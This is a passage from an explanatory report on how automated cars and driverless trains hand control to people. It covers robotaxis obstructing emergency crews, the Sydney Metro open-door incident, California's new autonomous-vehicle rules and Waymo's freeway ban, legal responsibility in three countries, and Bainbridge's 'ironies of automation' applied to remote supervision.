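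The ISO requirement is stricter, but Kröger and Brettin find that the standards do not specify in detail how to return a vehicle to traffic or take it away for repair. A person could presumably meet the requirement by pressing a button without understanding why the car had stopped.

Neither rule would clearly have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, even if it had applied there. Both rules restrict a vehicle from leaving an MRC, but the robotaxi was still pulling over to reach one, so it was arguably not yet in an MRC. To close this gap, a rule would have to cover any movement after a collision, whatever the manufacturer calls the initial stop.

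### When staying and moving are both unacceptable

An operator may have no acceptable choice. Suppose a car's steering becomes unreliable in a tunnel without a hard shoulder, and the car stops in a live lane. Traffic may hit the car if it stays there, but moving it risks a swerve into another vehicle. Kröger and Brettin warn that such a decision could also create legal problems for the operator.

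They propose restricting the ODD to prevent the dilemma. A car should not drive where an MRM would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if the ADS can normally handle the road. In the example, the manufacturer would have to exclude the tunnel or show that the car could always get out of it. Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle to vehicles that depend on a remote operator.

A car with a fault could also drive further before it stops. This could get it out of a short tunnel, but it takes longer than an ordinary MRM and requires enough working equipment to keep driving. A backup steering system might therefore let a manufacturer keep some roads in the ODD that it would otherwise have to exclude.

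A strict restriction could exclude many bridges, tunnels and stretches of motorway without a shoulder. Human-driven cars also break down there, and society accepts that risk to some extent. A 2021 paper by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, which Kröger and Brettin cite, offers a more flexible test. It judges whether an MRC is acceptable by considering how often MRMs occur, how risky the stopping position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the stop. If *n* is the number of stops a year, *r* the risk per minute and *T* the average duration in minutes, the yearly risk is roughly

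*R* = *nrT*

If risk is proportional to the total time stopped, ten stops of 45 minutes carry the same risk as 45 stops of 10 minutes in the same place. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by making equipment more reliable or stationing recovery trucks near a tunnel.

This approach could keep useful roads open, but a low yearly average doesn't help an operator whose car is already stuck in the tunnel. An ODD restriction would prevent that case, but it works only for dangers that engineers have foreseen, so it cannot remove all the stops in Kröger and Brettin's group of unexpected causes.

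### Robotaxis that emergency crews had to move

In a city, a stopped robotaxi may be most dangerous to people further down the street who are waiting for help. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of such cases in *When Stopping Fails*. After a shooting in Austin that left three people dead and 14 in hospital, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance heading to the scene until first responders steered it away by hand. The robotaxi had not hit anything, and the researchers do not link any of the deaths to the delay.

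Around ten robotaxis stopped at about the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023 and blocked narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and a police officer had to intervene. San Francisco's transport agency also reported robotaxis blocking fire stations. Crews sometimes had to follow a complicated procedure before they could take over manually.

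A stopped robotaxi harms emergency services mostly by taking up their time. If a crew of four spends five minutes moving a car, it loses 20 minutes of working time. More importantly, a patient waits five minutes longer, and the delay may spread if the crew is then late for its next call. Reaching the company can take much longer, as a dispatcher found during the San Francisco blackout. A count of the robotaxi's collisions would include none of this lost time.

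Tandon and colleagues rely on news reports, hearings and statements from city agencies, which show that these problems recur but not how often they occur per mile. Human drivers also block emergency vehicles, though a driver can usually move as soon as a firefighter asks.

They suggest developing cars that can interpret uniforms, gestures and spoken instructions, and finding better places for cars to pull over. Interpreting a firefighter's instructions would help only if the car could still drive itself. A car whose ADS has failed needs a simple manual mode or, if it has no steering wheel, some other way to be moved. The next section covers cars that don't follow police directions.

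A firefighter beside the car can look underneath it, and so is often better placed than a remote operator to authorise a move. But in an emergency, the crew needs to know how to move the car without first calling the company. More crews will need that training as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

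## Who may overrule whom, and who is responsible?

A firefighter overrules a machine by steering an empty robotaxi out of an ambulance's way, and automatic train protection (ATP) overrules a driver by braking a train that is going too fast. Either the person or the machine can be wrong, so companies and lawmakers have to settle in advance whose decision takes priority. As a rule, it should be easy for either one to stop a vehicle, and much harder to make it move when the other would keep it stopped. Responsibility for the outcome should go to whoever had the time, information and power to decide, but in practice it often goes to whoever was nearest.

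### When the machine overrules the person

On 21 April 2024, a Sydney Trains driver took a passenger train through a turnout, where trains change tracks, at 101 km/h. The limit was 25 km/h. Sideways force in a curve grows with the square of speed, so it was about 16 times as strong as it would have been at the limit. The force threw the driver from the driving position, but the train did not derail, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary, *Lack of effective risk controls prior to Blacktown rail overspeed event* (2026).

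The driver had not reacted to signals that called for a lower speed. According to the summary, this was partly due to expectation bias, which makes people see what they expect to see. ATSB's *Train overspeed by run 805K, through BN 318 turnout, Blacktown* adds that an ATP project had identified this turnout as high-risk, but the state transport agency later revised its plans and did not install the extra protection.

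A train taking a turnout at four times the speed limit is the best case for letting a machine overrule a driver, because the limit is known exactly and no driver has a good reason to exceed it by that much. ONRSR, Australia's national rail safety regulator, has since monitored temporary speed restrictions at such turnouts, and the operator has secured money for the preliminary design of automatic train protection (ATP) there.

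Machines can also override passengers. Melbourne's 1980s Comeng trains lacked effective door locks, so passengers could force the doors open while a train was moving. ONRSR (2026) reports that improvements have practically eliminated the problem, with no cases between July 2025 and February 2026. Passengers still need an emergency release, because a lock they could never override would be dangerous in a fire.

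The case for letting the machine overrule the person is weaker when the person has better information. ATP compares a measured speed with a known limit, whereas automatic emergency braking has to interpret what its sensors detect. A truck driver whose brakes come on for the shadow of a bridge needs some way to keep going. A driver trapped between the barriers of a railway crossing may have to break through one, and a car that automatically braked for the barrier would leave the driver in front of a train.

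If ATP stays active while a person drives the train manually, the driver and ATP can each correct some of the other's mistakes. This safeguard was missing in the Kuala Lumpur collision.

### When the person overrules the machine

A person can overrule automation in several ways, and each can go wrong differently.

| Means | What it sets aside | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | The automation's choice of speed | A startled person brakes hard in front of a truck |
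| Accelerator | A decision to slow down or wait | Someone presses the wrong pedal |
| Steering wheel | The automation's chosen path | A knee or a falling arm turns the wheel |
| Bypass switch | A sensor or an interlock | The person skips the check that the switch assumes |
| Reset | An alarm or a hold | The person clears it without finding the cause |

Swiss researchers tested having a remote operator override two automated vehicles that made emergency stops for harmless objects, such as branches and plastic bags. The operator either steered around the object or drove over it at less than 1 km/h. Sauvain interviewed the project's leaders for *When no one is behind the wheel*, and they judged both methods practical and safe.

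This override is reasonable because the vehicle moves slowly. In the tests, operators could manoeuvre well at up to 6 km/h with a delay of up to 850 milliseconds. During that delay, a vehicle travels 1.4 metres at 6 km/h and about 24 centimetres at 1 km/h. The project leaders know of no tested method for higher speeds. Even at low speed, though, the operator has to be certain that the object is a plastic bag, since the Cruise robotaxi was travelling at no more than 12 km/h when it dragged a woman.

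People can also override the automation by accident. The technology news site The Information reported in 2018 that a Waymo test driver in California had fallen asleep that year and touched the accelerator, which switched the automation off. With nobody driving, the minivan hit the median. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, pressing the accelerator firmly enough should trigger a transition demand instead.

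Designers can make accidental overrides rarer by requiring a firmer push, two separate actions or proof that the person is paying attention. These safeguards also slow down someone who has noticed a real danger, so they are better suited to a bypass switch than to a brake, because people should have time to think before using a bypass switch.

Remote staff need similar distinctions. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) separates a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time, from a fleet manager, who watches many. Either might order a vehicle to stop or release it to drive on, because giving the order takes little time. But the researchers doubt that a fleet manager knows enough about any one vehicle. This matters more for a release, because an unnecessary stop usually only delays the vehicle.

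### Why stopping should need less agreement

A calculation shows why it matters whether an override stops a vehicle or keeps it moving. Suppose a person and a machine each miss 1 per cent of real dangers and wrongly detect danger in 2 per cent of harmless situations. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Real dangers missed | Needless stops in harmless situations |
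|---|---|---|
| One of them decides alone | 1% | 2% |
| Either can stop the vehicle | 0.01% | About 4% |
| Either can keep it moving | About 2% | 0.04% |

If either the human or the automatic system can stop the vehicle, together they miss a hundredth as many dangers as one of them would alone, but make about twice as many needless stops. They miss about twice as many dangers as one alone if either can keep the vehicle moving when the other wants to stop it.

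The benefit shrinks if the controller's mistakes are related to the machine's. A controller who releases a train because its sensors now report a clear track will repeat any mistake in that report. The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe. A burning train in a tunnel may need to continue to a station, so controllers need the power to prevent a stop in a tunnel as well as to order one.

### The open door in Sydney

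On the morning of 2 April 2025, a crowded driverless train left Chatswood station in Sydney with a door open. Staff had overridden the door by hand, and the train entered a tunnel, travelling at up to 99 km/h.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train*, reports the operator's account of how the incident began. The operator identified a door fault at 8:01 a.m., and the control centre tried to fix it remotely. When this failed, controllers told two staff members on the train to close the door by hand. The chief executive of Sydney Metro, the public body responsible for the line, later said the door "was manually overridden" but the procedure "was not fully followed", according to City Hub's *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review*. The door was not fully secured when the train moved off.

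The two staff members on board stood by the opening and kept passengers away. An electronic sign above the opening read "This door is out of service." The control centre applied the emergency brakes.

Accounts differ on where the train stopped. The operator said that day that staff guarded the door until the next station, where they closed it. The regulator later said that the train stopped in the tunnel between Chatswood and Crows Nest so that someone could close the door by hand. Railway Supply's *Sydney Metro safety faces scrutiny after open door incident* reports that the train ran with the door open for two minutes.

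A door interlock normally prevents a train from moving unless every door is closed. Staff can usually isolate a faulty door, which removes it from this check so that one broken sensor doesn't strand the train, but they must first make sure the door is closed and locked. The sign suggests that staff had isolated the door in Sydney, in which case the interlock would have ignored the one door that was open. Investigators would have to confirm this, but it fits ONRSR's enquiry, which focused on the interlock, the isolation procedure, training and communication between staff.

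Sydney Metro's chief executive said that the system had responded correctly. The braking was correct, but a person should not have been able to get the train moving with the door open. Designers could let the isolation switch work only when a separate lock has physically secured the door. They could also limit a train with an isolated door to a low speed until a controller has seen a picture of the door. The British principles for unattended trains go further when something obstructs a door and forbid any reset that would let the train move.

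The train was at a platform, so the staff also had the safer option of letting everyone off and sending it away empty. The transport minister said overriding the door by hand was the wrong procedure in the circumstances, and the operator quickly tightened its rules on manual overrides.

The railway union suggested that pressure to run on time led to the override. The minister denied this and said there was no evidence that the timetable came before safety. Both claims are hard to test because trains ran every four minutes at that hour, and staff would have known without being told to hurry that a train standing at Chatswood would soon delay the next one.

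### Fire crews at a train door

Emergency crews also need to be able to overrule a driverless train, although they don't know its equipment as well as the operator's staff do. The operator's log of an evacuation exercise on Sydney Metro, in *Incident FRNSW CEO Update*, shows how crews' actions can conflict with the system's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:10 | The control centre remotely opens the doors on the side of the emergency walkway. |
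| 15:16 | Firefighters outside the train twice activate an emergency release on the opposite side. The control centre has not authorised this door, which is not part of the exercise. |
| 15:17 | Firefighters activate a release on the walkway side, where the doors are already open. |
| 15:19 | All doors close automatically after a ten-minute limit. |

Requiring authorisation for the far side makes sense, because passengers who leave there may step down onto the track. But a fire crew may need that side if the walkway is full of smoke, and the controllers may be too busy to answer. The closing doors are more worrying. The operator notes that they worked as designed, but emptying a full train could take more than ten minutes, and someone would have to reopen the doors during the evacuation.

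### California's rules for police and fire crews

California has new rules on how police and fire crews can direct driverless vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised them twice after public comment between April 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. An emergency official can also send a company an electronic geofencing request, which marks an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid within two minutes. A company that ignores the request may lose its permit or have it restricted. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* also reports that police can now cite the company for its vehicles' traffic violations. Companies have 72 hours to give the DMV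 details of an incident, or 24 hours in serious cases, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

With a geofence, a car doesn't have to interpret gestures, and one request can redirect a whole fleet. At 30 km/h, a car covers a kilometre in two minutes, which is far enough to leave most emergency scenes. But a geofence doesn't help if the car has broken down or is blocked in, and two minutes is too long if an ambulance is already behind it. In these cases, firefighters still need a way to move the car by hand.

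An answer within 30 seconds is also useful only if the person who answers can act on the call. A call centre that just takes messages and passes them on could easily meet the rule. A stricter test would measure the time until the car moves.

### Why Waymo left the freeways

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes two recent events behind the order. Three robotaxis had entered a stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

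In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights flashing to hold back the vehicles behind it. Officers do this to clear debris or reach an accident. No sign explains it, but most drivers understand that they should stay behind. In Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a journalist who has driven in several traffic breaks points out that a car that gets past the patrol car may meet people working on a road they believe is empty.

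Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after the cars had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the cars returned to freeways in July. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite those corrections and an earlier restriction.

Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's order covers only California. After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars still run on ordinary streets. On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. The remedy is a software update.

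The California DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the department can now limit a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in certain weather. The department can therefore keep a company's cars off freeways while still allowing them on other streets.

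Waymo says that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Its crash rate per million miles is also falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Even if both points are true, they don't answer the DMV's concern, because a crash rate doesn't include the times a car disregards an officer or drives past a barrier without crashing.

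### Whose directions should a car follow?

A car also has to decide who is entitled to direct it. Hogan asks what it should do if it loses sight of the police officer directing it, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer. A human driver judges whether someone is an officer from a uniform, a parked patrol car and the behaviour of other drivers.

The difference between stopping and moving also helps decide whose signals a car should obey. A car can reasonably stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, whether a police officer, a road worker or a bystander who has seen a child run into the road. It should need better evidence that the person has authority and that the junction is clear before it drives through a red light on their signal. This would let pranksters hold up robotaxis, which is a nuisance, but not send them into crossing traffic.

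Remote assistants could help identify an officer, but they too can misjudge a scene, as happened with the Austin school bus. If an assistant and an officer beside the car disagree, the officer's order to stop should prevail, because the officer can see the street directly and may know about a danger around the corner that the car's cameras can't show.

### Responsibility in Britain, Germany and Switzerland

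Britain, Germany and Switzerland all allow for vehicles with nobody in the driving seat, but assign responsibility differently. The table simplifies their rules.

| Stage | Britain | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation drives | The company that obtained authorisation for the vehicle answers for how it drives | The manufacturer answers for the system, and the keeper for maintaining the vehicle and arranging supervision | An operator in Switzerland must monitor the vehicle |
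| The vehicle needs help | A licensed operator, if nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it | A technical supervisor approves manoeuvres or deactivates the vehicle | The operator gives support |
| A person drives remotely | The vehicle no longer counts as driving itself | Separate rules for remote driving apply | The operator counts as the driver |
| Somebody is injured | The insurer generally pays first and may recover the money from whoever was at fault | The keeper is liable regardless of fault, with compulsory insurance | The keeper is liable regardless of fault, with compulsory insurance |

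#### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A company therefore can't call a car self-driving while relying on a person to catch its mistakes. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have met this definition, because a safety operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene.

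In a car that may hand over control, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The immunity ends when the person takes over or, if they don't respond to a transition demand, after a set period. The person keeps other duties, such as insuring the vehicle, throughout.

The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information about their vehicles or to give false or misleading information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Most of this is not yet in force. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

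#### Germany

Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since 2021 and a detailed ordinance since 2022. Under these rules, the technical supervisor must be a natural person, so a company cannot fill the role with software. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must respond when it reports a problem.

A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving in Germany since December 2025 for a five-year trial period, although Wolf and colleagues describe it as still prohibited. A German company can therefore choose between a supervisor who approves what the vehicle proposes and a person who steers it remotely, with different rules for each.

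#### Switzerland

Switzerland's ordinance, which took effect on 1 March 2025, requires the operator to be in the country. This would rule out supervising a Swiss service from the Philippines, where Waymo has two of its sites. The main benefit is probably legal, because Swiss police can question an operator in Switzerland far more easily than one abroad.

It is less clear when a Swiss operator may drive remotely. Sauvain's interview describes an operator who takes manual control of a vehicle that can't resolve a situation itself, and who counts as its driver while doing so. Kröger and Brettin say that if the automation can't move a vehicle out of its minimal risk condition, only a driver on site may do so. The accounts are consistent if an operator may remotely drive a vehicle that is merely stuck, but one that has completed an emergency manoeuvre needs a driver on site. A company planning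 a service would need the authorities to confirm that reading.

The Swiss researchers also found no legally required standard training for all operators. How well operators are prepared therefore depends on their employer, even though they can become legally responsible as drivers within seconds.

### Does the person merely absorb the blame?

The main objection to these arrangements is that the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. The objection is best known as the "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

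Kröger and Brettin support the objection on technical grounds. An operator may go from having almost nothing to do to handling a stranded vehicle under time pressure, perhaps with incomplete data and several other vehicles to supervise. They consider errors rather likely in such conditions and think there are limits to handing the machine's dilemma over to a person. Even so, they think outside help is indispensable, at least while these vehicles are being introduced.

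The objection fits some of the cases in this report much better than others.

| Person | Time to act | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff in the Cruise crash | None before the car moved again | Video and audio only once it was already moving |
| Dutch remote driver correcting a misread signal at 125 km/h | About 1 second | A camera picture of the signal |
| Operator in Tempe | Nearly 4 seconds after the curve | A clear view of the road, but no timely alert |
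| Staff on the Sydney train | Enough to refuse to let it leave | An open door in front of them |

It would be unfair to hold the Cruise staff responsible for the dragging, and nearly as unfair to expect the Dutch driver to catch every misread signal. The Tempe operator could have acted in time, but investigators also found serious failures at Uber, and only she faced criminal charges. The Sydney staff could see the door was open, but they may not have known that the train was about to leave or whether a controller expected them to confirm the door was shut.

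One reply to the objection is that people must still answer for decisions they were able to make. A controller who releases a train without looking at an available picture of the track still bears some responsibility, even if their employer trained them poorly. Ending individual responsibility altogether would also weaken the authority of staff who refuse an unsafe order.

It is better to judge a mistake by how easily the company could have foreseen it. A confidential report to OTSI, the transport safety investigator in New South Wales, concerned the door logic on another type of Sydney train. The danger could arise if a guard did not follow the correct sequence for closing the doors. OTSI accepts this in its *CSIRS Outcome Report* (2025), but points out that any distraction could make a guard miss the sequence. It therefore asked Sydney Trains to investigate the equipment problem instead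 of dismissing it as a matter of discipline. The person who reported the danger had already told the operator's executives and had not heard of any action.

The same reasoning applies to the open door at Chatswood. Calling it human error identifies who made the last mistake, but some member of staff was always likely to leave the procedure unfinished on a busy morning. ONRSR's enquiry examined the interlock and communication rules as well as staff training, so the operator has more to correct than the conduct of two people.

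Holding the company responsible, as California does for traffic violations, puts pressure on the people who can change the software, hire more staff or keep the cars off a difficult road. But the company can still pass that pressure on to its assistants. Waymo immediately suspends the certificate of an assistant who makes a mistake, regardless of what the screen showed or how many requests were waiting.

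## What makes a handover to a person work?

A handover works if the person taking over has enough time, knows what has happened and has practised recently. Automation tends to undermine this by taking away the routine work through which people learn how a system behaves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and much of its argument applies to control rooms for trains and cars.

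### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which is usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over is harder than ordinary operation because something has usually gone wrong. The operator needs more skill but has had less chance to maintain it. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and leaves the output swinging around the target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner again. They may also be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy adjustments caused a strange response.

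Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. In some plants, people who controlled the process by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act within seconds must decide with far less information.

Having a person watch the automation does not solve this, because people stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same could happen when a British controller records the cause of a train's stop.

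She also expected the problem to get worse. The people who monitored the first automated plants had run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Similarly, most of today's remote assistants grew up driving cars themselves.

### What later evidence supports

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched a pointer on a clock-like dial for an occasional double jump. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. They still caught most of the jumps, so Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" is too strong. But even one missed danger in six is far too many if nothing else protects the vehicle. The distracted operator in Tempe and the Dutch remote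 driver who found supervision harder to concentrate on than driving fit the same pattern.

The evidence on skill loss is more mixed. In a 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, planning the next step and recognising failed instruments. Manual skills seem to last better than Bainbridge expected, but her concern about thinking skills, which a remote assistant needs most, looks justified.

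A remote operator also has to understand a scene without having seen what led up to it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness* argues that this understanding is likely to be poorer and to develop more slowly than a driver's, because the operator depends on second-hand information. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to the specialists who design people's work. These specialists use training, procedures, design and automation to make people's behaviour less varied, but few of these measures would work if people didn't adapt to circumstances. The Tokyo controller adapted by starting to hold trains after feeling the earthquake, before the warning sounded. But the staff in Sydney who left a door procedure unfinished also departed from what the designers expected. A good handover therefore has to let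 people adapt while protecting passengers when those adaptations go wrong.

### How many vehicles can one person watch?

Earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from 2 to 12, partly because most researchers had not separated watching vehicles from helping them. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports an experiment at Coventry University that tested only watching.

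*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a study in which 24 participants each watched three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute trials. The display showed video from each car, a timer for how long it had been stationary and a message explaining why. The cars stopped for about 20 seconds on average, and most stops needed no help. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop that might require intervention, such as staying put after a traffic light turned green. Participants had to decide whether to assign the car to another operator, who was imaginary.

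The researchers measured performance, workload, decisions and situation awareness, which means how well someone understands what is happening and what may happen next.

| Cars watched | Longer stops per 15 minutes (calculated) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 to 5 | Participants tended to intervene unnecessarily |
| 5 | 7 to 8 | Best situation awareness |
| 7 | 10 to 11 | Still within the best range for monitoring |
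| 9 | 13 to 14 | Accounts differ |

According to the paper's abstract, participants could temporarily handle nine cars without a significant loss of performance. But Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) states that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both may be true, because with 24 participants a considerable drop can easily fall short of statistical significance. This evidence does not justify a company planning a whole shift around nine cars.

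Even the range of five to seven may not apply to a real control room. The trials lasted half as long as Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive, and something happened every few minutes. A person watching five reliable cars might wait hours for a stop that needed help. The participants were experienced drivers but new to monitoring.

Remote staff took 13 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 50 km/h travels 181 metres in that time. This delay is another reason not to rely on them to prevent a collision.

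Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* that one person supervises more than 30 vehicles in some commercial models. Waymo's figure of about 43 cars per assistant isn't directly comparable, because its assistants only answer requests. If each assistant instead watched five to seven particular cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need about 430 to 600 people on duty instead of 70. Keeping the staff that small therefore depends on the cars detecting when they need help. The ratio of people to vehicles also affects whether the business is profitable, as Koopman points out in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*.

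### Eight principles

The accidents and experiments support eight principles, some more strongly than others. An accident can show that a missing safeguard mattered in one case, while an experiment can measure an effect, usually under simpler conditions. "Professional judgement" in the table means that specialists have good reasons for a principle but no direct test of it in these handovers.

| Principle | Main support | Main cost |
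|---|---|---|
| The vehicle has an automatic fallback if nobody answers | Accidents and incidents | More stops, some of them in bad places |
| The person has enough time to understand the situation | Experiments | Longer stops and more capable vehicles |
| Exactly one party has control, and both acknowledge a change | Professional judgement | An extra step before the person can act |
| The person sees the cause of the stop and the evidence for it | Accidents and one experiment | More cameras and data, and possible distraction |
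| Protection stays active after the handover | Accidents | A faulty sensor may block a safe movement |
| Release comes only after someone has found the cause | Accidents | Longer waits, including for injured people |
| Staffing allows for simultaneous requests | One major incident and calculation | Staff with little to do on ordinary days |
| People practise regularly | Experiments in aviation and professional judgement | Simulators and paid time away from service |

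### An automatic fallback and enough time

Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically wherever this is simple and cheap. A metro train at a platform fits that description well, an aircraft in flight does not, and a car on a motorway is somewhere in between. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she thought automatic protection necessary whatever it cost. Where reliable protection was impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she concluded that nobody should build the process. Kröger and Brettin's proposal to keep cars out of tunnels where they could not stop acceptably follows the same logic.

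A fallback has to cover every reason a person might not respond, including staff being too busy, as in the San Francisco blackout. But with a fixed deadline, a vehicle may stop just before a helpful answer arrives.

The fallback can also give people time. Once a vehicle has stopped somewhere tolerable, the operator may have minutes to examine the scene, and Bainbridge noted that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Extra time is less useful if the vehicle has stopped in a live motorway lane. Designers should set any remaining time limit to suit slow responders, since an average of 13 seconds means that some people took longer. The Coventry participants also only had to decide whether a car needed help, not solve its problem.

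### One party in control

Suppose a remote driver wants to take control of a stopped car. The car offers control, the driver accepts, and the car confirms that the driver has it. The automation remains responsible for holding the brakes until the acceptance arrives.

If the acceptance gets lost, the driver sees no confirmation and knows to wait. If the confirmation gets lost, the car waits for commands from a driver who doesn't know that they have control. Adding more confirmations can't completely solve this, because the last one can always get lost. The car must therefore keep its brakes on until the driver's commands arrive, and stop again if the commands cease.

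Bainbridge cites research concluding that people who share work with a computer need to know which tasks it is handling and how. Otherwise, they will have the same problems as a team whose members don't know who is responsible for what. The European rail study follows this principle in its rule that an unanswered request for control counts as refused. The case of the sleeping Waymo test driver shows why acknowledgement matters, but neither example shows how many errors it prevents.

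Braking is the exception, because neither party should have to wait for an acknowledgement before stopping the vehicle.

### The cause and the evidence

An operator learns very little from the message "Stopped" alone. If the message also reports that a sensor detected contact at the front left, and comes with video of the previous ten seconds, the operator can check whether that explanation for the stop makes sense. In Tokyo, the controllers restored power without any picture showing that the train had derailed.

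People may accept the machine's explanation too readily. In the Coventry experiment, participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a car signalled for help, and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. Following the messages was sensible there because they were mostly useful, but in service the same habit could make an operator repeat the vehicle's mistake. A good display would show what the sensors measured separately from what the software inferred.

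In the same experiment, an alert normally turned the border around a car's video amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. The researchers left out this alert during one long stop in each trial, expecting participants to overlook it. Instead, participants became more likely to intervene, whether or not the car needed help. The alert seems to have reassured them that the car had detected the stop.

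Bogg and Birrell attribute the interventions partly to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. That fits their finding that participants intervened more often the longer a car stood still. Over half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when participants could not see how far along the passengers were. But there is a simpler explanation for the interventions when the alert was missing. The border apparently stayed green, the colour for a moving car, while the timer showed that the car was stationary, so anyone who noticed had good reason to suspect a fault.

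Bogg and Birrell suggest that a car should confirm when it is working as expected and send no message when it is uncertain. Silence seems a poor way to signal uncertainty, because a broken connection also produces silence. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" is safer. The cars in the experiment already had a message for stops where they might need help, and a real car could use something similar.

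More information also has drawbacks. Some participants wanted video from inside the cars, which would help with boarding but would also mean filming passengers. Coventry University reports that participants found too many messages distracting.

### Protection and release

A person who takes over may make mistakes that the automation would have prevented, so protection should stay active wherever possible. Some protection was missing in both the Kuala Lumpur and Tempe collisions.

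Bainbridge generally preferred checking the effect of an operator's actions to checking the order of the steps. An interlock that detects an open door works the same way however staff try to close it, which leaves them free to deal with an unusual fault. Checking the order would be necessary only if the order itself mattered.

Automatic protection becomes a problem when it fails. A broken obstacle sensor might hold a train indefinitely on a clear track. Staff then need a bypass, preferably one that overrides only the broken sensor and keeps the train slow enough to stop within the distance they can see.

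The Cruise and Tokyo accidents showed that moving a vehicle or restoring its power before anyone knows why it stopped is dangerous, even if its protection is working. But finding the cause takes time, and a burning train may have to leave a tunnel before the cause is known. Designers therefore need to define such exceptions in advance, so that an operator under pressure doesn't have to invent one.

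### Enough staff and enough practice

Keeping enough people available for a surge like the one in the San Francisco blackout is expensive. They cannot simply watch fewer cars each on quiet days, because the Coventry participants tended to interfere when they had only three. Spare staff could instead practise in a simulator and return to the desks when requests increased. Some of their paid standby time would then also serve as training, though nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

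Real incidents won't give assistants enough practice. If a particular kind of emergency happened once every million miles, Waymo's fleet, which drives about 4 million miles a week, would have four a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. If the emergencies were shared evenly, each assistant would handle one about every 17 months. A more reliable fleet would give them even less practice, which is why Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training.

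Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. Making the real system fail more often to keep people alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so operators also need general strategies for investigating a problem. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

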